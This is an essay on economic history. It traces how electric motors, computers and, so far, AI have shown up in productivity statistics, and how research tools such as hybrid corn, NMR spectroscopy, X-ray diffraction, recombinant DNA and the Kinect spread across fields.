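Machine makers were also slow to change. In 1901 most machine tools still came with pulleys for a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models for individual motors, which was easier than redesigning them. The engineer F. B. Duncan argued that year that electric operation would make no permanent advance until motor and tool "are designed for each other". A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

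Nikola Tesla invented a simple, cheap alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later, but its speed was hard to vary. Factories with general-purpose machines therefore kept using direct current, even though the growing utilities were less and less likely to supply it. This became less of a problem in the 1900s as manufacturers bought more specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. Devine leaves open whether the new motors encouraged the specialisation or the other way round.

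Customers also needed engineers, because buying motors did not automatically make a factory more productive. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Economists who model general purpose technologies expect suppliers and users to wait for each other to invest. Detroit Edison paid for part of its customers' investment to end that wait.

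The last item in the table, new management of work, came partly from changes outside industry. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States. The war cut this off, and Congress then restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep the workers they had. That suited an electrified plant, where materials flowed quickly from one machine to the next and one unreliable worker could hold up the rest. Employers in the more advanced industries began to prefer high-school graduates. David and Wright doubt that the schools taught skills specific to electrified factories, and suggest that employers mainly took a diploma as a sign that someone could follow instructions and learn new routines.

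In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David generalised from cases like this one that such a set of changes typically takes "decades, rather than years". Countries that started later could be faster. Britain created its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that starts later can copy a finished system without repeating the mistakes of the first.

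### How much of the surge came from electricity

Some economists doubt that electricity deserves credit for the rise in factory productivity, or even that it was a general purpose technology. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology*, tested the second claim with historical patent citations. If a technology prompts inventions in many sectors, later patents from many fields should cite its patents. According to Petralia's (2018) summary, Moser and Nicholas used patents owned by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the hypothesis. Petralia calls the patent evidence as a whole inconclusive, since either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the available measures can't identify the ones that do.

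The second possibility seems more likely. An owner who moves the looms into a better order makes the kind of change that David and Devine describe, but has nothing to patent. By the 1920s, electric motors were forty years old, and many of the basic inventions were much older. The patent result is evidence about where new inventions came from in one decade, and has little bearing on whether electricity raised factory output.

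*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) makes a similar objection and examines Swedish industry with a statistical test of whether two series move together over the long run. Electrification raised energy productivity (output per unit of energy) in the broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. This supports the view that electricity did more than replace another source of power. But energy was a small part of total cost, so the result does not establish a large effect on total factor productivity.

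Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) pose a more serious challenge in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They rebuilt the American productivity figures for 1899–1941 across 38 sectors, accounting better for the workforce's rising education. They found that education explained more of the growth than Kendrick had thought, and estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3% a year, compared with his 1.7%. They then ran a regression similar to David's on the new data and rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity and other great inventions drove productivity growth.

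Bakker and colleagues still give the great inventions a substantial role. Four clusters of technology, including electricity, account for just under 40% of productivity growth over the whole period if spillovers are excluded, and could account for 55% in the 1930s if they are included. The rest came from a wide range of sectors, including construction, farming and food. Like David and Wright, Bakker and colleagues find that growth was widespread, but they attribute it to how well the American economy replaced old firms and methods with new ones. The two explanations overlap, because if the main obstacle to unit drive was old plant that still worked, an economy that readily scraps old plant will electrify sooner and gain more from doing so.

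Lo and Sutthiphisal's *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* also gives some reason to doubt the importance of spillovers. It examines late nineteenth-century American inventions that applied electrical technology in other industries, and finds that knowledge flows between industries had little influence on where those inventions arose.

In a companion paper, *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (1999), David and Wright conclude that the surge came from electrification and the change in the labour market together. Both happened in the United States in the same decade, so their effects are hard to separate with American data alone.

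Britain offers a rough check on how much electricity contributed to the American acceleration in productivity. British factories caught up in electrification during the 1930s, and real wages had also jumped after the war, but David and Wright argue that Britain's training system and management adapted less well. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, an acceleration of 1.3 percentage points, against 4.6 in the most comparable American series. Even if electricity caused all of the British acceleration, an effect of the same size would explain only a little over a quarter of the American one, about half the share that David's regression implied. The comparison may understate what electricity could do in a healthier economy, because Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing its old export markets in the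 1920s.

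## How computers came to raise productivity

Paul David wrote about electric motors to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists still call this the Solow paradox. Computers of a given quality had been getting at least 20% cheaper every year and companies were buying more and more of them, but American productivity growth had slowed.

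Productivity growth accelerated after 1995. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) put growth in total factor productivity since that year at 2.7% a year, roughly double the average of the previous 25 years. That figure is hard to reconcile with later data. In the series used in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. Output per hour, which also reflects the effect of extra equipment, grew by nearly 3% a year in the boom and about 1.5% a year in the 2010s (Syverson, 2026). On either measure, the boom lasted about a decade, as the factory boom of the 1920s had.

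The length of the delay depends on what counts as the start of computing. The first commercial computers, the Ferranti Mark 1 and the UNIVAC I, reached customers in 1951, and Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971.

| Counting from | Years to Solow's remark (1987) | Years to the acceleration (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| The transistor (1947) | 40 | 48 |
| The first commercial computers (1951) | 36 | 44 |
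| The microchip (1959) | 28 | 36 |
| The first commercial microprocessor (1971) | 16 | 24 |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson place Solow's remark roughly two decades into the computer era, which implies a start in the late 1960s. The microprocessor is a fair starting point for the personal computer, but large companies already had mainframes when it appeared, so it is a late starting point for computing as a whole, much as Watt's engine is for steam power.

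Even the 1995 end date only became clear later. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model, with data only up to 1997, to estimate the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth. The probability was rising but far from conclusive, even though the model used revised figures that nobody had at the time.

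### Returns inside firms

The national figures could not show whether computers had helped the firms that used them. The economist Robert Gordon argued that the productivity gains were mostly in the industries that made computers, with little sign of any in the industries that bought them. Early studies of individual businesses gave conflicting results. Two found no benefit in a set of 60 business units from the early 1980s, while later work on about 350 large firms found high returns.

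Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. As their 2000 draft, with 600 firms, explains, they subtracted the growth that labour and ordinary capital should have produced from each firm's output growth. They then tested whether the remainder was larger in firms whose stock of computers had grown faster. If computers are an ordinary investment, an extra dollar a year spent on owning them should add about a dollar a year of output.

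Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that, over one-year intervals, computers added roughly as much to firms' output as a normal return on the investment would predict. When they compared each firm with itself five to seven years earlier, the contribution was up to five times as large. They conclude that firms were also making large, slow investments that the usual calculations leave out, such as reorganising work.

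Measurement error can explain part of this pattern. Yearly figures on a firm's computers contain random errors, which bias the estimated effect of computers on productivity towards zero. These errors matter less over seven years, when the real changes are bigger, so the estimate would rise somewhat even if computers raised productivity immediately. Firms with good managers may also buy more computers and grow faster for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used several statistical methods to address such biases, but a fivefold difference probably overstates how much returns grew with time.

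Seven years was also the longest interval their data allowed, so the full delay inside a firm may be longer, though it still looks much shorter than the 24 to 48 years in the table. Much of the national delay must have come from firms starting at different times, and from the years when computers were too expensive and too few to matter. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that computers were raising productivity in firms well before the gains appeared in national statistics.

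### What firms bought besides the hardware

One wholesaler in the 2000 draft illustrates the other investments. It installed a computer system to manage its inventory and then restructured how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm held far less stock of each product but carried many more products, so its total inventory barely changed and did not reflect the improvement.

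The necessary investments fall under four headings:

- **Software**, including the work of adapting and repairing it.
- **Process redesign**, such as moving orders from paper or telephone to a website and teaching customers to use it.
- **Decentralised decisions**, so that employees who have the information can act on it.
- **Skills**, both in handling the machines and in managing the reorganised firm.

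AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of another article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing, whereas a mill owner who put in an electric motor but kept the line shafts still saved some coal.

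Most of this spending never appears on a balance sheet, so economists estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets missing from its accounts. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found in 2002 that each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, which suggests nearly $11 of other assets for every dollar of computers.

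The standard error was about $4, so the data are reasonably consistent with anything from $4 to $20. The figure combines training, software and redesign without separating them. It depends on investors having valued these firms correctly, and it includes the cost of disruption when a firm installs new equipment quickly. Even at $4, hardware was the smaller part of the total cost.

### Delayed gains across industries

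Basu and Fernald's *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology* tests the timing in a different way, using data on whole American industries from 1987 to 2004. If computers need a lot of uncounted preparation, an industry's productivity should rise some years after it invests. It may even fall during the investment, because staff are reorganising and learning.

Basu and Fernald found that productivity growth accelerated broadly after the mid-1990s, mainly in industries that used computers, which counts against Gordon's view. Industries that had added computer capital quickly in the 1990s tended to see larger accelerations in the 2000s. Among industries with similar earlier investment, those that added computers fastest in the 2000s did worse. A later American study, *ICT as a general purpose technology*, also found that computer investment was associated with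 lower productivity at first and a gain later.

These tests can't observe the reorganisation directly. In *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues compare the United States with Britain, where productivity did not accelerate. They use computer investment as a stand-in for the complementary investments, and acknowledge that it might be inadequate on its own. An industry that bought computers and changed nothing else therefore looks the same in the data as one that also reorganised its work.

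### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm is an investment, but national accounts treat it as a running cost. If a firm pays a team to put up an office building, the building counts as output, but if it pays the same team to redesign its procedures, the new procedures do not. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson worked out how this affects measured productivity.

Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year with fixed staff and equipment. In years 1 to 3 it moves some employees from production to redesigning the work. Each unit of output given up this way permanently raises annual output by 0.25 units, starting the following year.

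| Year | Output given up for redesign | Uncounted capital at start of year | Counted output | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 103 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 103 | 100 |

In year 2, for example, earlier redesign work adds 0.5 units of output and current redesign work takes away 6, leaving 94.5. A statistician who counted the current work as output would get 100.5. They would also count the 2 units of earlier work as capital, which contributes 0.5 units of input, so true productivity is still 100. By year 4 the redesign is finished and the firm makes 103 units, apparently from the same inputs as before.

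The redesign was a good investment, since the firm gave up 12 units in all and gains 3 every year. But true total factor productivity never changed. Measured productivity dipped and later rose because the accounts left out the investment.

The general formula follows from the growth-accounting equation. Let $g_Y$ be the growth of counted output, $g_K$ of capital and $g_L$ of labour, and let $s_K$ and $s_L$ be the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The usual calculation finds measured productivity growth, $g_A$, from

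$$g_Y = s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + g_A$$

Now suppose uncounted investment is worth a fraction $u$ of counted output and grows at the rate $g_I$. Counting it adds $u \times g_I$ to the growth of output on the left. Somebody must also own what it creates. Wages are already fully counted, so the extra income belongs to capital, whose share rises from $s_K$ to $s_K + u$. With $g_A^*$ for true productivity growth, the equation becomes

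$$g_Y + u\, g_I = (s_K + u)\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + g_A^*$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves the measurement error:

$$g_A^* - g_A = u\,(g_I - g_K)$$

The statistics understate productivity growth when uncounted investment grows faster than the capital stock, and overstate it when that investment grows more slowly. If the two grow at the same rate, there is no error, however large the investment is.

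To estimate $u$, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson multiply measured spending on the new equipment, as a share of output, by the uncounted investment that goes with each dollar of that spending. If computer spending is 1% of output and each dollar goes with $9 of uncounted investment, $u$ is 9%. If investment grows by 8% a year and capital by 3%, measured productivity growth is 0.45 percentage points a year too low.

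They applied this to three kinds of American investment. Research and development had hardly any effect, even though each dollar spent was associated with two to three dollars of market value, because spending had grown steadily for decades. Computer hardware had a moderate effect, which by 2016 had turned into a slight overstatement of growth. Software had by far the largest effect, and in 2017 its J-curve was still in the early phase, when growth is understated. They had no direct estimate for software and assumed about $10 of market value per dollar invested, close to the older figure for computers.

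The J-curve is therefore a poor explanation of Solow's paradox. The gap between measured and corrected productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, because investment in computers had previously been too small a share of output. Crafts and Woltjer's comparison with earlier technologies fits the 1980s better, since it suggests that economists expected too much too soon.

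The statistics understated productivity growth during the boom because firms were investing heavily in ways that went uncounted. In the 2018 calculations, correcting for this investment raises growth in 1995–2004 from 1.63% to 2.53% a year, and in 2005–2017 from 0.40% to 0.85%. The boom therefore does not look like the later part of the curve either, where growth is overstated. The correction also makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, at 1.68 percentage points instead of 1.23.

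Brynjolfsson and colleagues later lowered their estimates, putting true productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), keeps the 2017 figure. Even with these revisions, the official statistics would have missed about 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year between those dates.

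### AI in the productivity statistics

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked for AI's effects in the same data. They did most of their analysis in June 2026 and published it in November. They find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think this mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

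According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, more than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it daily. The report puts the share of firms using AI at about 20% in Census Bureau data and 58 to 78% in other surveys. These estimates differ because the surveys ask different respondents and word the question differently, as with the Census Bureau and McKinsey figures that Baily and colleagues compared.

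Firms that use AI tend to confine it to a few functions, such as marketing, finance and IT, and use it relatively little in research and development. But Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and cite AlphaFold as an example. This could happen despite firms' low use of AI in research if a few laboratories account for most of the progress.

The pickup in productivity growth is modest. Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. The pickup began when AI investment was still small, so he doubts that AI alone started it, though AI could be contributing by now. When he compared sectors, those that had adopted AI more tended to have larger gains, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It becomes much stronger without retail, which had a large gain and little AI, though Syverson admits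 that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, find that productivity has grown faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, but that the trends have stayed fairly steady.

Total factor productivity shows even less sign of a boom. By the end of 2025, Abdelrahman and Foerster's model gave a 57% chance that the economy had entered a period of high growth when they used output per hour, but only 21% when they used total factor productivity. The two measures had diverged similarly in 1996. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the whole measured pickup to slower growth in hours worked, unless the statistics are missing a great deal of capital.

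Other economists already see AI's effect in the productivity data. Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that the 2025 data show the economy moving from investment into a "harvest phase", according to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. His co-author Daniel Rock thinks the effect now showing up comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up yet. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data and now also sees signs of AI in the national figures.

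The J-curve makes this disagreement hard to resolve. A small measured effect could mean that AI is doing little, or that it is raising productivity but firms' heavy, uncounted spending on reorganising hides the gain. Suppose uncounted spending on AI equals 1% of national output and grows by 40% a year, while capital as a whole grows by 3%. By the formula, official figures would then understate productivity growth by 0.37 percentage points a year, about half the size of the recent pickup in output per hour. If the spending equals only 0.1% of output, the understatement is less than 0.04 points.

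Official statistics don't record this spending, so economists can't look up which case applies. In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson instead calculated how much hidden AI investment it would take to explain the shortfall in American growth in 2017. Firms would have needed to spend about $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times their measured investment in AI. The three economists found hidden investment on that scale plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller.

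Adoption surveys offer some indirect evidence for 2026. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that use of AI was widespread but shallow. A firm whose employees occasionally ask a chatbot for help has probably not spent much on redesigning their jobs. If most firms are like that, the simpler explanation for the small effect on productivity is that they have barely started, and the statistics are missing little investment. A few large companies that are reorganising heavily would be an exception, because they could account for much of the spending while barely changing the share of firms in a survey.

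## How research tools crossed fields before AI

AlphaFold's closest precedents are tools that people used to discover or invent other things. In *Scientific instrumentation and university research* (1994, first published in 1992), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that economists had neglected such tools. He wrote that basic research in one discipline has often affected the economy through the instruments it produced and their later uses. He gave only a preliminary account of how this happened, without measurements, so the dates when tools spread have to come from the histories of particular tools.

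### Hybrid corn had to be bred again for each region

Hybrid corn is the best-measured case, although it spread between farming regions and not between sciences. To produce it, a breeder first pollinates plants with their own pollen for four or more years, discarding poor specimens. The resulting inbred lines are weak and yield little. Crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some crosses turn out much better than the original corn.

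G. H. Shull suggested crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908, but the seed was too expensive because it had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed crossing two plants that were themselves crosses, so that farmers' seed could grow on a vigorous plant.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, called the crop "an invention of a method of inventing". Jones had made it practical to breed better corn for a particular place. Breeders then had to repeat that work for each place, because a hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season was of little use where the season was longer or the insects were different.

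Griliches had figures for the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and year. Nearly everywhere the share followed an S-shaped path, so he summarised each state with a logistic curve:

$$P = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids and $t$ is the year, counted from 1940. The *ceiling*, $K$, is the level at which the share settles. The *slope*, $b$, sets how fast the share approaches the ceiling, and $a$ moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share grows at the rate $bP(1 - P/K)$, which is small at first because few farmers have switched, largest when the share is half of $K$, and small again near the ceiling.

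A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting date. Griliches defined the *origin* as the date when hybrids covered 10% of the ceiling acreage. Setting $P = 0.1K$ gives $a + bt = -2.2$, so the origin is $(-2.2 - a)/b$. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes $4.4/b$ years. The table applies this to five of his 31 states.

| State | Origin | Slope | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (% of acreage) |
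|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Wisconsin | 1936.5 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91 |
| Kentucky | 1940.1 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90 |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78 |
| Alabama | 1947.8 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80 |

Alabama reached half of its ceiling acreage of hybrid corn about 14 years after Iowa reached half of its own. About 12 of those years came from Alabama's later start, measured by when hybrids covered a tenth of the ceiling acreage, and only about two came from slower adoption afterwards. Griliches thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for being slow, because nobody could sell them a satisfactory hybrid before the middle 1940s.

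That split depends on the 10% rule, and by the time a region reaches 10%, some farmers have already chosen hybrids. Griliches checked the rule against yield trial records, which showed the first year that hybrids clearly beat the old varieties. The two methods ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, and the trial date was about two years earlier on average. A two-year error would still leave most of Alabama's delay on the supply side.

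Breeding a corn hybrid cost about the same for any region, but the returns differed greatly. In the Corn Belt, salesmen sold almost 90% of the seed by visiting farmers individually. Southern farms planted less corn and were more isolated, so companies sold through stores and had less reason to enter the market. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that seed producers arrived later in regions where corn acreage was sparser.

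Similarity to the Corn Belt mattered too. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length and can often share a hybrid. Public research could also make hybrids available sooner. Experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began breeding early and did more than the importance of corn in their states would have predicted, while most southern stations produced little of value until the mid-1940s.

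Griliches could not say how much each of these factors contributed, because places unlike Iowa also tended to be poor markets for seed. When he put the factors into one regression, at most one was statistically significant at a time. Hybrid corn may have reached Alabama late because nobody expected to make money selling it there, or because Iowa's breeding lines grew badly in the state.

Profit also explains much of the difference in slopes. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn in every region, so they added more bushels per acre on good land than on bad. Even in Iowa, almost no farmers planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time they tried them. Still, hybrids went from 6% of the state's corn in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Other things being equal, that raised Iowa's average yield by roughly 12 to 17%. The productivity lag, counted from Jones's proposal, was 22 years.

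Scientists in a new field may have to wait for a version of a general research method that works on their data, just as Alabama had to wait for a suitable hybrid. If ecologists have no such version, a survey will find hardly any users among them. They will seem to be resisting the technology, when they may just be waiting for a version they can use.

### Nuclear magnetic resonance, from physics to chemistry

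Chemists also had to wait for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), though not as long. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field they absorb radio waves at a frequency that depends on the type of nucleus and the strength of the field. Two groups of physicists discovered this effect independently in 1945–46. For several years afterwards, only physicists and physical chemists who built their own equipment used the technique.

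Nuclear magnetic resonance began to interest chemists more widely between 1949 and 1951, when researchers found that the signal from a nucleus depends on the atoms around it. A spectrum could therefore reveal a molecule's structure. Organic chemists had been working out structures by breaking compounds apart and reasoning from the fragments, which could take research groups decades for a complicated natural product.

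*A Lead User of Instruments in Science* (Reinhardt, 2006) describes how chemists got NMR spectrometers, following the organic chemist John Roberts and his dealings with Varian Associates. Varian was a Californian company with roots in Stanford's physics department, and in the early 1950s it was the only company selling the instruments. A notice in Physics Today's *Equipment and Techniques* (October 1953) described Varian's model V-4300 as a way to identify the components of a mixture and work out structural formulas.

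| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Two physics groups discover NMR |
| 1949–51 | Researchers find the effects that reveal chemical structure |
| 1953 | DuPont buys one of the first commercial spectrometers |
| 1955 | Roberts's spectrometer arrives at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) |
| Mid-1960s | Hundreds of chemists use the hydrogen-based methods |
| 1966 | Roberts begins work with carbon-13, later important in biology |
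| 1974 | He adds nitrogen-15 |

The transfer lag was seven or eight years to industrial chemistry and about ten to organic chemistry in universities. It was around twenty years to biology, judging by Roberts's own programme, though other laboratories may have got there sooner. An adoption lag in the strict sense can't be calculated, because "hundreds of chemists" is a rough count rather than a share of the field. But by 1962 the chairman of the National Science Foundation's chemistry panel was writing that no department could pretend to support modern chemical research without such instruments.

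Ten years is quick compared with steam, and Varian deserves much of the credit. Its staff were mostly physicists and engineers who did not know what chemists needed. In January 1953 the company opened an applications laboratory and put a chemist, James Shoolery, in charge. From 1954 he used a monthly advertisement on the back cover of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* to show a spectrum and explain how to read it. One early user recalled that scientists awaited these advertisements "as eagerly as they anticipated research articles". Varian added annual workshops in 1957. Shoolery also published 31 papers between 1953 and 1959, most of them with chemists outside the company.

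Roberts did the corresponding work among chemists. When he asked for a spectrometer, Linus Pauling, who ran chemistry at Caltech, thought an expert in physics and electronics should be in charge of it. Roberts disagreed, because he had seen organic chemists at Harvard run their own samples on an infrared spectrometer and interpret the results themselves, without waiting for a specialist, and he wanted the same for NMR. He and others turned a difficult piece of quantum physics into rules that ordinary chemists could apply, and he spread the rules through lectures and textbooks. He also made compounds that showed what the instrument could do, which would have been hard for physical chemists without his training in synthesis.

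Varian had its own research laboratory, so it was a rival to the scientists it supplied, and this sometimes strained the partnership. In 1956 a friend of Roberts complained that Varian's scientists had published joint results without his consent. Roberts warned Shoolery that customers would stop bringing their problems to a company that competed with them: "Your function has got to be to help people get started". Shoolery seems to have been more careful afterwards.

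The other obstacle was price. A spectrometer cost about $25,000, which oil and chemical companies could afford more easily than universities. Less than six months after Roberts received his, Varian announced a $1,500 device that made the spectra much better, and he had to buy it to keep up. He told the company that department heads first wondered how they could afford a spectrometer, then decided to wait a few years.

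Mill owners reasoned the same way in the early years of electric drive. Varian responded by selling upgrade kits for older machines, which made buying early less of a disadvantage. Public money also helped, particularly through the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The act eventually paid for infrastructure and teaching at many more universities. The Science History Institute's *Varian A-60 Proton NMR Console* dates Varian's A-60 to 1961, when this market was opening up.

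Nuclear magnetic resonance needed more development before biologists could use it. Chemists had mostly been measuring hydrogen, whose common nucleus gives a strong signal. The common isotope of carbon gives none, so Roberts had to work with the rare carbon-13 and help develop instruments sensitive enough to detect it. The National Academies' *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (2006) describes the same sequence as common, with instruments from atomic and molecular physics going first to chemists and then to biology and medicine.

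### When the physicists moved too

X-ray diffraction spread more slowly. When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into a pattern of spots from which a researcher can calculate the positions of the atoms. Max von Laue and his colleagues discovered the effect in 1912. According to a history published by the International Union of Crystallography, the early researchers were all physicists, and some found their training an embarrassment because choosing which substances to study required chemistry and mineralogy they had never learned.

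Researchers first worked out the structures of simple inorganic crystals. Organic molecules were much harder because of the phase problem. A detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the position of the wave's peaks, and calculating the structure requires both. According to the union's *Crystallography*, this problem slowed progress on organic structures. The famous biological result, the double helix of DNA, came in 1953, 41 years after von Laue's discovery.

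Several of the people behind that result had changed fields. Francis Crick had been a physicist. John Randall, a physicist who worked on microwaves during the war, turned to molecular biology afterward and brought Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin to King's College London, as the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* recounts. The instrument was decades old by then, but in the 1940s biology gained people who could use it and wanted to work on living matter.

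Researchers can move quickly when the rewards are obvious. Before the Second World War, most American universities did not teach solid-state physics. After the transistor was invented in 1947, the field became the largest branch of physics within years, according to Rosenberg's essay in BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*. Those physicists stayed within physics, where their training still applied, whereas Randall had to enter a science that was only beginning and find biological problems for his group.

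### Recombinant DNA and the open licence

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined pieces of DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy the result. Their method let biologists produce a chosen gene in quantity, and let companies use bacteria to make the protein it codes for. American regulators approved the first drug made this way, human insulin, in 1982. The nine years from experiment to approval included clinical trials.

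Stanford patented the technique and licensed it non-exclusively, so any company willing to pay could use it. With an exclusive licence, one firm would have decided which applications were worth trying. The difference matters for the kind of technology Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled, where every sector has to invent its own uses.

Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, used patents to test whether the method was a general purpose technology. They compared patents associated with Cohen and Boyer's with a control group of patents with similar origins, looking at whether the technology complemented others, how widely it applied, and whether it departed from earlier technology. Their results suggest that patent data can identify these characteristics.

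The control group makes this more informative than a count of the fields that cite a technology. Any successful patent from a good university might collect citations from several industries, and the control group helps show whether Cohen and Boyer's did so to an unusual degree. The comparison also weakens the suspicion, raised by the inconclusive patent studies of electricity, that patent data cannot identify a general purpose technology at all.

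But patents are a poor record of how a tool spreads through science. As Nelson (2009) points out, they cover only the inventions that people choose to patent, and firms often prefer secrecy. A botanist who clones a gene to see what it does will usually write a paper and patent nothing. The test is therefore mainly evidence about industry. It also can't isolate the effect of the open licence, because there is no comparison case in which the same technique was licensed exclusively.

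### A sudden fall in price

The launch of Microsoft's Kinect comes closer to an experiment. Kinect went on sale in November 2010 as a $150 games console accessory that tracked players' bodies with a depth camera. Within days, hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Researchers in robotics or computer vision could then use it to do what had previously required expensive equipment and much specialist skill.

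It is usually hard to tell whether cheaper tools attract researchers or a growing field leads to cheaper tools. The Kinect is an easier case, because Microsoft priced it for home users and few researchers could have predicted its release. If their work changed soon afterwards, the fall in cost is the most likely reason.

In a 2020 paper, "Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories", Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied how the arrival of the Kinect affected researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. They used software that sorts papers by topic to measure how far each researcher moved from earlier work. After the Kinect appeared, researchers produced more, and their topics became more varied and more distant from their previous ones. The effect appeared among people who already worked on motion sensing but was stronger among those who did not.

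In an earlier paper, "Understanding Team Knowledge Production" (2018), Teodoridis looked at the make-up of research teams. The cheaper sensor made it easier for specialists from other areas to contribute to motion-sensing research, because it provided some of what a team had previously needed from an expert.

The Kinect is strong evidence that cost and required expertise hold researchers back, but weaker evidence about how far a tool can spread across fields. Computer scientists and electrical engineers already knew how to program and could handle the sensor's data, and no laboratory had to develop its own version of the device. In the terms used for AlphaFold, this was close to plain reuse, where lags should be shortest.

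### More papers about methods

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, estimate that papers whose main contribution is a new method rose from about 20% of scientific output in 1980 to 40% in 2019. They analysed more than 3 million articles in the natural, medical, engineering and agricultural sciences.

There were too many papers to read, so the researchers trained a classifier on ten pairs of journals, each made up of a methods journal and a general journal in a similar area. The classifier learned which words in titles and abstracts distinguished the two types, and it sorted papers from these journals with 94% accuracy. The researchers then ran it on the remaining papers.

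Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share of methods papers had been growing by 0.11 percentage points a year, but between 1988 and 1991 it grew by 3.42 points a year, or about 10 points in three years. Krauss and colleagues link this to cheap personal computers, statistical software, digital instruments and the start of the Human Genome Project.

A jump that abrupt deserves some suspicion. Web of Science, the main database Krauss and colleagues used, has abstracts for most papers only from 1991, and a classifier that uses abstracts might well label papers differently once abstracts are available. They excluded papers without abstracts and report that papers with missing information were under 3% of the total, but the matching dates are still a concern. The classifier may also have learned to recognise recent writing. Some of the methods journals are new (*Methods in Ecology and Evolution*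 dates from 2010), and ordinary papers now mention software and algorithms far more than they did in 1980.

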